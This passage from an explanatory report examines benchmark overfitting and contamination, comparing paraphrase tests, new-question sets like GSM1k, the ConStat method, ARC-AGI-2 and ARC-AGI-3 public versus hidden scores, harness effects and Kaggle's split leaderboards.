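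In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 English datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which lets developers supply their own instructions. The datasets cover retrieval, classification, clustering and judging how similar two texts are. Three language models each wrote 15 instructions for every dataset. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, each dataset had 38 to 45 instructions left. The instructions averaged about eight words.

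For each model, the median standard deviation across instructions was 2 to 6 percent of the mean score. The variation was much larger in some cases, reaching 30 to 45 percent for BGE models on individual datasets. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the KaLM model scored 0.958 with its best instruction and 0.808 with "Assign a category to this text:".

Some default instructions suit the task badly. MTEB runs the BGE models on all 11 datasets with "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:", even when the task is judging the sentiment of tweets. The models' reported scores on three datasets, including the tweet dataset, are near the bottom of the range that other instructions produce. A developer who replaced this instruction would raise the public score without overfitting.

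Most models' reported scores were nevertheless above the median for their instructions. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to researchers trying several analyses and publishing the most favourable one, and they stress that it need not be deliberate. The scores may also be high for innocent reasons, such as developers training a model with the instruction they report or writing better instructions than a language model does. The study scored all instructions on the same data, so it doesn't show how much of the best instruction's lead would carry over to new probes.

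To see how rankings depend on instructions, the researchers gave one model its best instruction for each dataset and left the others with their defaults. In a harsher version, the others got their worst instructions. The table shows average ranks over 1,000 repetitions with randomly resampled datasets and instructions, where 1 is the best of six:

| Model | All use defaults | Best against defaults | Best against worst |
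|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| BGE large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BGE base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| BGE small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

A developer who tunes only their own model's instructions can therefore gain about one place with the smaller BGE models and little with the others. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen emphasize a larger change on the original 11 datasets, where BGE large rises from fifth place to third and overtakes E5. In the resampled results, however, BGE large stays behind E5, with an average place of 3.9 against 3.1. The harsher version, in which the developer also chooses the rivals' instructions, can put any of the six models first. It applies when a company runs all the systems itself to compare them with its own product, but not, as the researchers say, to a public leaderboard, where nobody chooses their rivals' instructions.

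### Rewording the test texts

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen cite an earlier paper, *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025), which reworded the MTEB texts themselves to counter overfitting. A language model, Gemma 3, wrote new paraphrases every time the evaluation ran, so developers had no fixed set of reworded texts to tune against. Frank and Afli repeated the evaluation six times for each of five embedding models.

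Across seven kinds of English task, scores fell by an average of 2.7 points. Classification scores fell by 5.8 points and retrieval scores by 1.3, though one model's retrieval score rose from 29.7 to 33.1. In a second group of datasets, covering 25 languages, the average drop was 1.2 points. Frank and Afli suggest that the larger English drop may come from overfitting to MTEB, but they don't claim that any particular model is more overfitted than another.

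One of the five models, all-mpnet-base-v2, serves as a rough control because it is older than MTEB. Its developers can't have tuned it to the whole collection, though they may have used some of the older datasets in it. It lost 3.0 points on average. Three newer models with higher scores lost between 3.2 and 3.7, and the fifth lost almost nothing. At most 0.8 points of the drop might therefore come from overfitting, and most of it probably comes from the rewording itself.

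Frank and Afli say one likely reason is that classification depends on keywords that a paraphrase may remove. In a first comparison of three paraphrasing models, those that changed more words also tended to cause larger drops. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Language models rated the similarity of English paraphrases to their originals at 4.2 to 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, but no people checked the English paraphrases. People did rate paraphrases in eight other languages, giving an average of 4.05, but they rated 13 percent of the Hausa pairs zero. In datasets that test sentence similarity, even a small change of meaning can change the correct answer.

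### GSM1k

The best-known test with entirely new questions is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wanted problems that resembled those in GSM8K but that no model could have seen. People read three GSM8K examples that needed the same number of steps, then wrote each problem without help from a language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

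They then tested whether the two sets were equally hard:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new ones may be slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models from before GSM8K or trained on older data, did about equally well on both. This is weak evidence, because such models solve few problems in either set.

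All the models answered with the same prompt format, so a gap on GSM1k reflects a model's training more than its harness. The largest drops were about 8 points, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems. Leading models at the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Even overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

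Zhang and colleagues also examined whether memorized test questions caused the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the most overfitted models assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that developers may have overfitted without training on the questions, for example by saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one with the best benchmark score. This is the same kind of selection as choosing the best of 20 prompts. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which fits that explanation.

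### ConStat

GSM1k relies on two sets being equally hard. *ConStat* instead estimates the difference in difficulty from reference models, and its test works in the same way for reworded questions, new questions and entirely different benchmarks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a public set and a comparison set. For the first two kinds of comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo reword the public questions or write about 1,000 new ones.
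2. Score a group of reference models on both sets. The researchers used 20 models, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random.
3. Sort the scores on each set separately and pair them by position, the lowest with the lowest and so on. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
4. Find the suspect model's comparison score on the curve and read off the public score that would normally go with it.
5. Subtract this expected score from the actual public score. The difference is the estimated inflation.
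6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly resampled questions and reference models, to obtain a lower bound and a p-value.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the comparison set. The curve gives an expected public score of 37 percent, because the public set is harder. The model scores 72 percent on the public set, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the comparison score from the public score would give only 12 points.

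To test the method, the researchers trained 61 models on benchmark questions, 46 of them on the original wording and the rest on paraphrases. They trained on only half of each benchmark, so they could use the other half to measure the true inflation. When *ConStat* compared benchmark scores with scores on new questions, it flagged 98 percent of the 61 models, and its estimates followed the true inflation closely. When it used reworded questions instead, it flagged 89 percent of the 46 models trained on the original wording.

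These are some of its results for publicly released models, in percentage points:

| Model and public set | Comparison | Public score | Estimated inflation | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | New questions | 39.0 | 8.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, ARC | New questions | 69.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2, GSM8K | Another benchmark, MathQA | 58.9 | 36.4 | 26.5 |

ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC Prize's games. The Mistral result agrees with GSM1k. The figure for Phi-2 is much larger than its 6-point drop on GSM1k, and the researchers suspect the format is the cause. GSM8K lets a model work through a problem in writing, but MathQA requires it to pick an option at once. A comparison set that differs this much from the public one also measures things other than overfitting.

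Some of the 20 reference models had a significant result on new questions, but none did on reworded ones, so a paraphrase test alone would not have flagged any of them.

*ConStat* defines contamination as an inflated score that doesn't generalize, whatever the cause. Its method needs only scores, so an evaluator could apply it to whole retrieval systems with tuned prompts. However, it would be hard to find enough reference systems that nobody had tuned on the same public probes.

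### When rewording hurts an untuned system

Suppose the university's rulebook contains the line "Notice period for excursions: ten working days". A keyword-based retriever ranks passages by the words they share with a question, usually giving more weight to rare ones. "What is the notice period for excursions?" shares three important words with the line, so the retriever finds it. "How far ahead must staff announce an outing?" shares none of them, and the retriever may return "Staff must announce fire drills" instead. The system then fails even though nobody has tuned it to anything, so the failure isn't overfitting. It is still a real weakness, because staff who use different words from the rulebook will have the same trouble.

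Wording also affects how language models score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), researchers reworded the options in multiple-choice questions from the easier part of ARC. Accuracy rose by 8 to 14 percent when they replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase that the model rated highest, and fell by 12 to 13 percent when they reworded only the wrong options. The same model could therefore score above or below its public result on the same questions, depending on which options were reworded.

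Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They wrote several paraphrases of each question and discarded those that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. All 13 models' GSM8K scores were lower when averaged over the different wordings, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 94.0 to 89.2 percent.

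Overfitting is unlikely to explain most of this drop. It should lower a model's score at least as much on new problems as on reworded ones, but GPT models had lost little or nothing on the new problems in GSM1k. Faulty paraphrases are another possible cause. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed that both questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. If a few percent of the paraphrases had a different correct answer, a model that answers most GSM8K questions correctly would lose about as many points as these models did. However, Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several judges did not change their conclusions.

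The average score can also stay the same while many individual results change. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, a small Qwen model got 16.9 percent right both in the original wording and when the researchers took the most frequent result for each question across wordings. Yet the results for 23 percent of the questions changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted. An evaluator with only one paraphrase per question could easily mistake such changes for an effect of tuning.

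Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two 7-billion-parameter models did worse on reworded ARC questions, and called this consistent with both contamination and sensitivity to wording. Without an untuned control, we can't tell which explanation is right. *LastingBench* also reworded questions without changing their meaning and took the drops in score as a sign of memorization, a stronger conclusion than such drops support.

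A small change in the score isn't conclusive either. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chat assistants use long-term memories, compared 50 items with their paraphrases. On one measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36 to 34 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68 to 76 percent. The researchers concluded that wording had little effect, but Gemini's 8-point rise is only four items, and a sample this small can't rule out a moderate effect.

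### When a tuned system passes

A paraphrase test can also miss overfitting. Yang and colleagues trained language models on reworded test questions and then gave them the original questions. The larger of two Llama 2 models rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU, while the smaller rose from 14.6 to 86.7 percent on GSM8K. The usual contamination check, which searches for long runs of words shared by the training data and the test, found nothing because Yang and colleagues had written the paraphrases to avoid such runs.

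The experiment shows that what a model learns from one wording can carry over to another. *ConStat* ran a paraphrase test on GSM8K, comparing scores on the original questions with scores on reworded ones, which the experiment did not do. The test caught the deliberately contaminated models except those that had trained on paraphrases or had seen the questions only once. The paper describes both situations as more likely in practice than heavy training on the exact wording. For the models that were caught, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large when the comparison used new questions instead of reworded ones.

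They raise the same objection to *CLEANEVAL*, an earlier paper by Zhu, Hao and colleagues that rewords contaminated questions and discards any rewording that changes the meaning. A model trained on paraphrases would score well on the reworded questions too.

Both experiments changed a model's weights, but a developer could get a similar result with the harness. Instead of writing one rule for "field trips", the developer could have a language model write 20 phrases with the same meaning and add a rule for each. The system could also store the public questions with their answers and use an embedding model to find the nearest match to a user's question. It would then answer Janet's question correctly in almost any wording, but if the question changed from 16 eggs to 20, it would probably still return the stored answer of $18.

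Handling many wordings is also a legitimate improvement. If the 20 phrases help with field trip questions outside the public set, the developer has made the search better. A paraphrase test can't distinguish such an improvement from a table of stored answers.

### A procedure for a paraphrase test

An evaluator who wants to test the university's assistant could do the following:

1. Fix the version of the assistant and choose an untuned control. The version from before the month of repairs is a good choice, because it has the same model and documents.
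2. Write about five paraphrases of each public probe without looking at either system's answers, and change the vocabulary as well as the word order. If a language model writes them, it should be a different one from the assistant's. Keep the paraphrases from the developers.
3. Check that the answer is unchanged. Automatic checks can remove obvious failures, but a person should then answer each paraphrase from the rulebook without seeing the key, as the second solvers did for GSM1k. Discard any paraphrase that leads to a different answer.
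4. Run both systems on every version of every probe with the same settings and scoring, and record which passages they retrieve.
5. For each probe, subtract the share of paraphrases that a system gets right from its result on the original, which is 1 or 0. Then subtract the control's difference from the assistant's.
6. Average these excess drops over the probes. Their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of probes gives the standard error.

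Suppose the assistant scores 91 on the original questions and 79 on the paraphrases, while the control scores 62 and 58. The excess drop is (91 − 79) − (62 − 58) = 8 points. If the standard deviation of the excess drop across the 100 probes is 45 points, the standard error is 4.5, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17. This is only weak evidence of overfitting to the wording. Counting the 500 paraphrases as independent questions would make the interval much too narrow. More paraphrases would reduce the noise from wording, but the evaluator would still have only 100 separate questions.

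The evaluator should keep all the probes in the comparison, even though a system can't lose points on probes it got wrong in the original wording. The developers wrote their repairs for probes that the old version got wrong, so using only those that both systems get right would remove the questions where overfitting is most likely.

Researchers can also check where the original score falls within the spread of scores on reworded probes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports this comparison for six benchmarks, using 1,000 random samples of paraphrases for each. If the assistant's original score of 91 is higher than nearly all its scores on paraphrases, while the control's 62 is in the middle of its own, the original wording gives the assistant an advantage that the control doesn't get.

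The retrieved passages help explain why a score drops after rewording. If both systems stop finding the right passage when a question no longer contains the rulebook's words, the search method is the likely cause. If only the assistant stops finding it, the evaluator can look for a rule that depended on the old wording, remove it and rerun the probe.

An excess drop of zero would not rule out tuning to the public probes, because rewording does not change the effect of the extra weight given to the facilities handbook. To find out whether that weight makes other answers worse, the evaluator needs new questions about other parts of the rulebooks.

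## Public and hidden scores in competitions and on leaderboards

Competition organizers can write hidden probes before anyone enters, so they don't have to rely on rewording public ones. The meaning of the gap between public and hidden scores then depends on how they divided the probes between the sets. ARC Prize tried to make the public and hidden parts of ARC-AGI-2, its 2025 benchmark, equally hard. But for ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, it deliberately made the public part easier than the hidden part and different from it.

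### ARC-AGI-2: sets of equal difficulty

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two human testers had solved, and it calibrated three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each: public, semi-private and fully private. A system that has not overfitted should therefore score about the same on all three. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the semi-private set for the earlier ARC-AGI-1 as "used to assess overfitting".

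Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a solver that had the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced the result in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. Three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce up to 29 candidate answers. Some candidates come from reading the grids as text, some from looking at them as pictures, and some from writing a program that transforms them.
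2. If the early candidates agree strongly, the solver skips the rest.
3. Three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates, including the reasoning behind them, and name a first and a second choice.
4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two grids with the most points become the two attempts.

Land used the public evaluation tasks to choose the mix and number of candidates and the judges' settings. The solver then scored 76.1 percent on those tasks and 72.9 percent on the semi-private ones. Land takes the roughly three-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting.

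The data are compatible with that, but also with a good deal of overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −8 to 14 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of three points, each set would need roughly 2,900 tasks.

More tasks would not solve a second problem, which is that the two runs took place under different conditions:

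| | Public run | Semi-private run |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Land | ARC Prize |
| Programs written by GPT-5.2 | Model could test and revise them | Model wrote each one in a single attempt |
| OpenAI's service | No problems reported | Many failures and retries |
| Cost per task | $19.69 | $38.99 |
| Score | 76.1% | 72.9% |

ARC Prize ran the semi-private tasks in a mode in which OpenAI retains no data. This mode switches off the tools that GPT-5.2 needs to test its programs, and nine of the 29 candidates depended on those tools. The missing tools and the failures of OpenAI's service probably both lowered the semi-private score, so the gap may overstate the overfitting. Land could check this by rerunning the public tasks with the tools switched off, which would cost about $2,400 at the price of the first run, but repeating the service failures would be harder.

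A plain model's scores can help show how much harder the semi-private tasks are than the public ones. Symbolica (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 59.8 percent on the public tasks, and its official semi-private score in Land's comparison is 52.9 percent. That is a drop of about seven points, compared with three for the tuned solver. GPT-5.2 is a suitable reference because it supplies up to 21 of the solver's 29 candidates. The excess gap (the solver's drop minus GPT-5.2's) is about −4 points, which gives no sign that Land's choices overfitted the public tasks. But its standard error is about 8.5 points if we treat the four scores as independent, so moderate overfitting is still possible.

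### What equally difficult sets can miss

Land also ran the solver on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which had played no part in its design, and it scored 94.5 percent. This is good evidence that the harness works on more than the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The test was blind for Land, but the underlying models may have been trained on many puzzles of this type.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its next benchmark, gives an example of such practice. ARC tasks store colours as numbers. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that included neither the benchmark's name nor the key to the colours, but in its reasoning the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC key does. ARC Prize concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

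According to the paper, a developer can exploit the similarity between public and hidden tasks without seeing a hidden one. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains on the solutions. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks are close to something in the training data. The trained model then does well on both sets, and the gap between its public and hidden scores stays small. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

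Because the public and hidden tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are similar, a large gap between the two scores would point to tuning on particular public tasks. That similarity also means that a small gap can't show whether a system would cope with a different type of puzzle. The tests of tuned prompts on LAMA had the same weakness.

### ARC-AGI-3: easier public games

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games. It made the public games easier for people and for AI, to introduce the format. The hidden games use a wider range of mechanics, overlap little with the public ones, and rely more on combining what the player has learned. Even a system with no overfitting should therefore score higher on the public games.

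The scoring doesn't remove this difference. It compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person takes, which corrects for the length of a level. But if a rule is harder to discover, an agent may never finish the level, and it then gets no credit however many actions people needed.

The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how large a gap to expect. With ARC Prize's official harness, the model scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the official leaderboard, which counts only hidden games. Its odds of success were about 1.8 times as high on the public set. If the same ratio held for a system that scored 50 percent on the public games, that system would score about 36 percent on the hidden ones, a gap of 14 points without any tuning. This estimate is only a guide because the ratio comes from one model, and that model came out after the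 public games, so its training data may have included material about them.

Chance adds to the uncertainty, because scores vary widely from game to game and a set of 25 or 55 games is small. If scores vary as much as those of Symbolica's agent, described below, the gap would have a standard error of nearly eight points even if the two sets were equally hard. Outsiders can't reduce this error by comparing similar games, because ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

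ARC Prize excludes public scores from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 percent on all the public games. A recording of one game is useless in another, so the gap between this program's public and hidden scores would be close to 100 points, caused entirely by fitting to the public set.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, lists an agent called Tycho with 100 percent on the public games in July 2026, four months after the games were released, and two other agents with at least 99 percent. Tycho can build and test a model of each game while it plays, which is a far better approach than replaying moves, but both approaches get the same public score.

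Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent based on GPT-5.6 won every public game. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. If those manuals covered the same games, Gemini's score shows how well a model can follow good instructions for a game, which is a useful skill but a different one from working the game out.

One of the agents that scored at least 99 percent began as a much weaker program. Rodionov developed the first version mostly on a single public game, LS20, and tested it on all 25 (*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, 2026). This tests generalization better than tuning on all 25 would, but Rodionov says only the private set can directly show how well the approach generalizes. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) similarly qualifies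 its own near-perfect results. Its experiments hid the games' names from the models, but newer models might still recognize a game by its appearance or by how it responds.

*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) goes further and claims that anyone can win all 25 public games by unintelligent means, such as repeating one action. This is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's checks, which were meant to exclude any level that random play solves more than once in 10,000 tries. But repeating one action is a different test from random play, so the checks may have missed a weakness in some games. To be convincing, the claim would need a list of winning actions for every game. The paper's agent solved only four of them.

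### ARC Prize's test of three-game harnesses

ARC Prize also ran an experiment on overfitting. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. Its paper reports two results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University:

| Game | No harness | Duke harness |
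|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ARC Prize describes the results as extremely uneven and calls them clear evidence that success with such a harness on seen games "does not translate to unseen environments".

The two examples don't support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games. If the researchers had not seen TR87 in any form, the 97.1 percent is a success on a new game, and the examples compare two unseen games, one where the harness helped a great deal and one where it didn't help at all. To show a difference between seen and unseen games, ARC Prize would need to report the average gain over the plain model for each group.

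BP35 is also an unusually hard game. Symbolica's agent scored 0.2 percent on it, its lowest score on any of the 25 games. Running a later version of the Duke harness with a much stronger model cost about $1,500 in total, of which $298 went to BP35. A score of zero on BP35 may therefore reflect the game's difficulty more than the quality of the harness.

Symbolica's results allow a rough version of the missing comparison. ARC Prize mentions that this company's harness, Arcgentica, had solved all three early public games before the benchmark's release. In Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the same harness with Opus 4.6 scored 36.08 percent on the full public set. The figure is Symbolica's own, but the company also published the score for each game, so we can separate the three early games from the rest:

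| Games | Number | Average score | Above 60% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public before release | 3 | 34.0 | 1 | 2 |
| The rest of the public set | 22 | 36.4 | 7 | 9 |

The agent did no better on the early games than on the others. The unevenness that ARC Prize noticed also appears in Symbolica's results, but it appears in both groups of games, so it doesn't depend on which games the developers had seen. The agent did badly on two of the three games it had supposedly solved, perhaps because the games or the harness had changed, or because results vary between runs.

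This is still weak evidence, because with only three early games the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 20 points. The comparison therefore rules out only a very large advantage for seen games. Symbolica published the result on the day of the release, which left little time for tuning on the new games, though someone may have done some.

ARC Prize has a second objection, which these results don't answer. In its paper, it distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which comes from knowing the particular games, from domain-specific overfitting, which comes from building a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A harness with domain-specific overfitting may work on every new ARC-AGI-3 game and be useless for anything else. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one user relayed Symbolica's claim that its harness is not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet,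 a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that it is "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to the prompts.

Chollet can be right about the prompts even though the harness works on games its developers had never seen. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the claim, as it did for the university's assistant. It isn't overfitting if Symbolica claims only to have built a good player of ARC-AGI-3 games, but it is if the score is supposed to show how Opus 4.6 would handle any unfamiliar problem, because people supplied much of the strategy. Testing that broader claim requires tasks from another field, since no hidden set of ARC-AGI-3 games can settle it.

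### Harness gains outside the public games

The Duke team later tried its approach on another game. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a simple harness that writes every action and its result to a file, which the model can search with code. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, coding agents scored an average of 18 points higher with the file than without it, and Opus 4.6 reached 42.4 percent.

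They also tested it on NetHack, a dungeon game with permanent death. Each agent played five games in a row. The best of the five scores averaged 24.5 percent for GPT-5.6 with the file and 13.5 percent without it. For Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3 and 5.1 percent. A trick that worked only for the early ARC games would not have raised NetHack scores, so this result counts against the strongest form of ARC Prize's conclusion. However, both tests are games, and a long record may help less elsewhere.

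The results for individual games also suggest why harness gains are so uneven. A memory aid helps when a game requires memory, whether or not the aid's developers have seen that game. In some ARC-AGI-3 games, the current screen shows almost everything a player needs, and agents did well with or without the file. In M0R0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in all five runs with the file and averaged 34.2 percent without it.

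Karten's *Continual Harness* describes another harness, in which an agent stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt. The agent had earlier played Pokémon games without hand-made tools, and a version of it scored 20.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its developers had finished that version with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, so the score isn't a pure test of transfer from Pokémon.

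OpenAI used two settings that already existed in its products to argue for general gains. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized earlier events instead of deleting messages. The public score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

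OpenAI chose the settings after reading failed attempts at the games, which is how tuning to public probes usually begins. But there were only two settings, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already used them, so they could hardly contain the solution to a particular game. The argument that a short prompt has little room to encode answers to specific probes applies even more strongly here. The experiment used only public games, so it couldn't show whether hidden games would benefit as much.

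Two months later, ARC Prize tested a newer OpenAI model with the same two features on hidden games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private set with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward its own notes. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Most of the difference is therefore unlikely to come from tuning the harness to the public games, unless the hidden games had leaked through OpenAI's servers.

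Each of those figures is the best of six reasoning settings, but this selection matters little to the comparison, because the worst Provider Adapter score was still 34 points above the best Standard one. Scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5 to 62.7 with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, turning reasoning off gave a higher score (35.2) than the low setting (17.5).

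ARC Prize's policy on harnesses has changed along with the evidence. In April 2026, it planned to keep them out of its official results because, in its view, a general intelligence should not need them. It also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial systems. Since September, it has reported results for both harnesses, with separate labels.

### Separating the harness from the games

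The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 is not a public-hidden gap, because both scores come from the semi-private set. ARC Prize kept the games fixed and changed part of the system. The two OpenAI models show the distinction:

| Model | Games | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
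| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Differences between scores in the same row show the effect of the harness. In the first two rows, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the hidden ones with the official harness. Subtracting its hidden score of 7.8 from its best public score of 38.3 would give a gap of 30.5 points, but 25 of those points come from the change of harness. None of these differences directly measures overfitting, because the public games are easier.

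Published comparisons often mix the effects of the model and the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score still rises substantially, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

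Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, compared its own score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 with the official score of 30.16 percent. Outside developers can run only the public games, so the difference almost certainly reflects both a new harness and easier games. This makes it poor evidence of either overfitting or how much "intelligence gets left on the table without a harness", as the company puts it.

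Harness gains on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks are easier to interpret. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent, a result that ARC Prize verified. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. The gain is real for this type of puzzle, but part of it may come from spending nearly 40 times as much. Chollet and colleagues say that the harnesses they have seen so far are domain-specific.

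### Kaggle's split leaderboards

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, makes two sets comparable more simply. The organizers usually collect one test set and split it at random. Competitors submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. During the competition, the *public leaderboard* shows scores on one part. After the deadline, scores on the other part decide the final ranking, called the *private leaderboard*.

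This avoids both problems with Land's comparison. A random split makes the two parts equally hard apart from chance, and both scores come from the same entry under the same conditions. However, only the scores on a public leaderboard are public. Competitors never see the answers to either part, so they can't do what the university's developers did and write a rule for a question they got wrong.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting by comparing entries' public and private scores on these split leaderboards in more than 100 competitions. If nobody has overfitted, an entry should be about equally likely to score higher or lower on the private part than on the public part. If competitors have fitted their models to the public scores, private scores should be lower, especially among the public leaders. The researchers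 found little evidence of substantial overfitting in most competitions. The exceptions tended to have small test sets, or public and private parts that contained different kinds of data.

This is reassuring about developers who see only scores, though many competitors also check their models on their own training data before trusting the leaderboard. It is much less reassuring about the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because developers can play, read and replay them. The competitions in the study also predate language-model agents and often had thousands of test examples, while each hidden ARC-AGI-3 set has 55 games.

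ARC Prize runs its own contests on Kaggle. In 2025, it used the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks for the running leaderboard and the fully private ones for the final ranking. The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, an average of about ten each, which limited how much any team could learn from its scores. The winner reached 24.0 percent on the private tasks. Competition rules restrict computing power, and the winning entry cost about $0.20 per task, compared with $39 for Land's solver, so the winner's lower score doesn't show that Land's 72.9 percent was inflated.

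The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest is a small example of scores on public games poorly predicting scores on hidden ones. ARC Prize awarded the first interim prizes for entries up to 30 June. The developer of forge, which placed third, said that results on the public games did not reliably indicate the leaderboard score. Forge could generate several possible actions, score them and choose between them, but its best run had these features switched off. The winners, Tufa Labs, also found that hand-made tools made their model perform worse.

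Overfitting could explain these reports, if features that looked helpful on the public games did nothing for the hidden ones. But ARC Prize designed the two sets to differ, so public results would predict hidden results poorly even if nobody had tuned to the public games. The small models in these entries may also have followed complicated instructions poorly.

Competitors often judge overfitting by how much the final ranking differs from the public one. This is a bad measure when many entries are almost equally good. Suppose that 1,000 entries have true accuracies around 70 percent, with a standard deviation of half a point. With 2,000 examples in each part, luck adds about one point of variation to every score. If luck is independent between entries and between the two parts, the correlation between public and private scores is

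0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

The entry in first place on the public leaderboard will then finish about 320th on the private one, on average. Its score will fall by nearly three points, even though its developers never reacted to the leaderboard. Real entries tend to fail on the same examples, so they share much of the chance variation in their scores, and their rankings usually change less.

Rankings can also change because the scoring changed, as happened to one of the Waterloo entries at TREC 2024.

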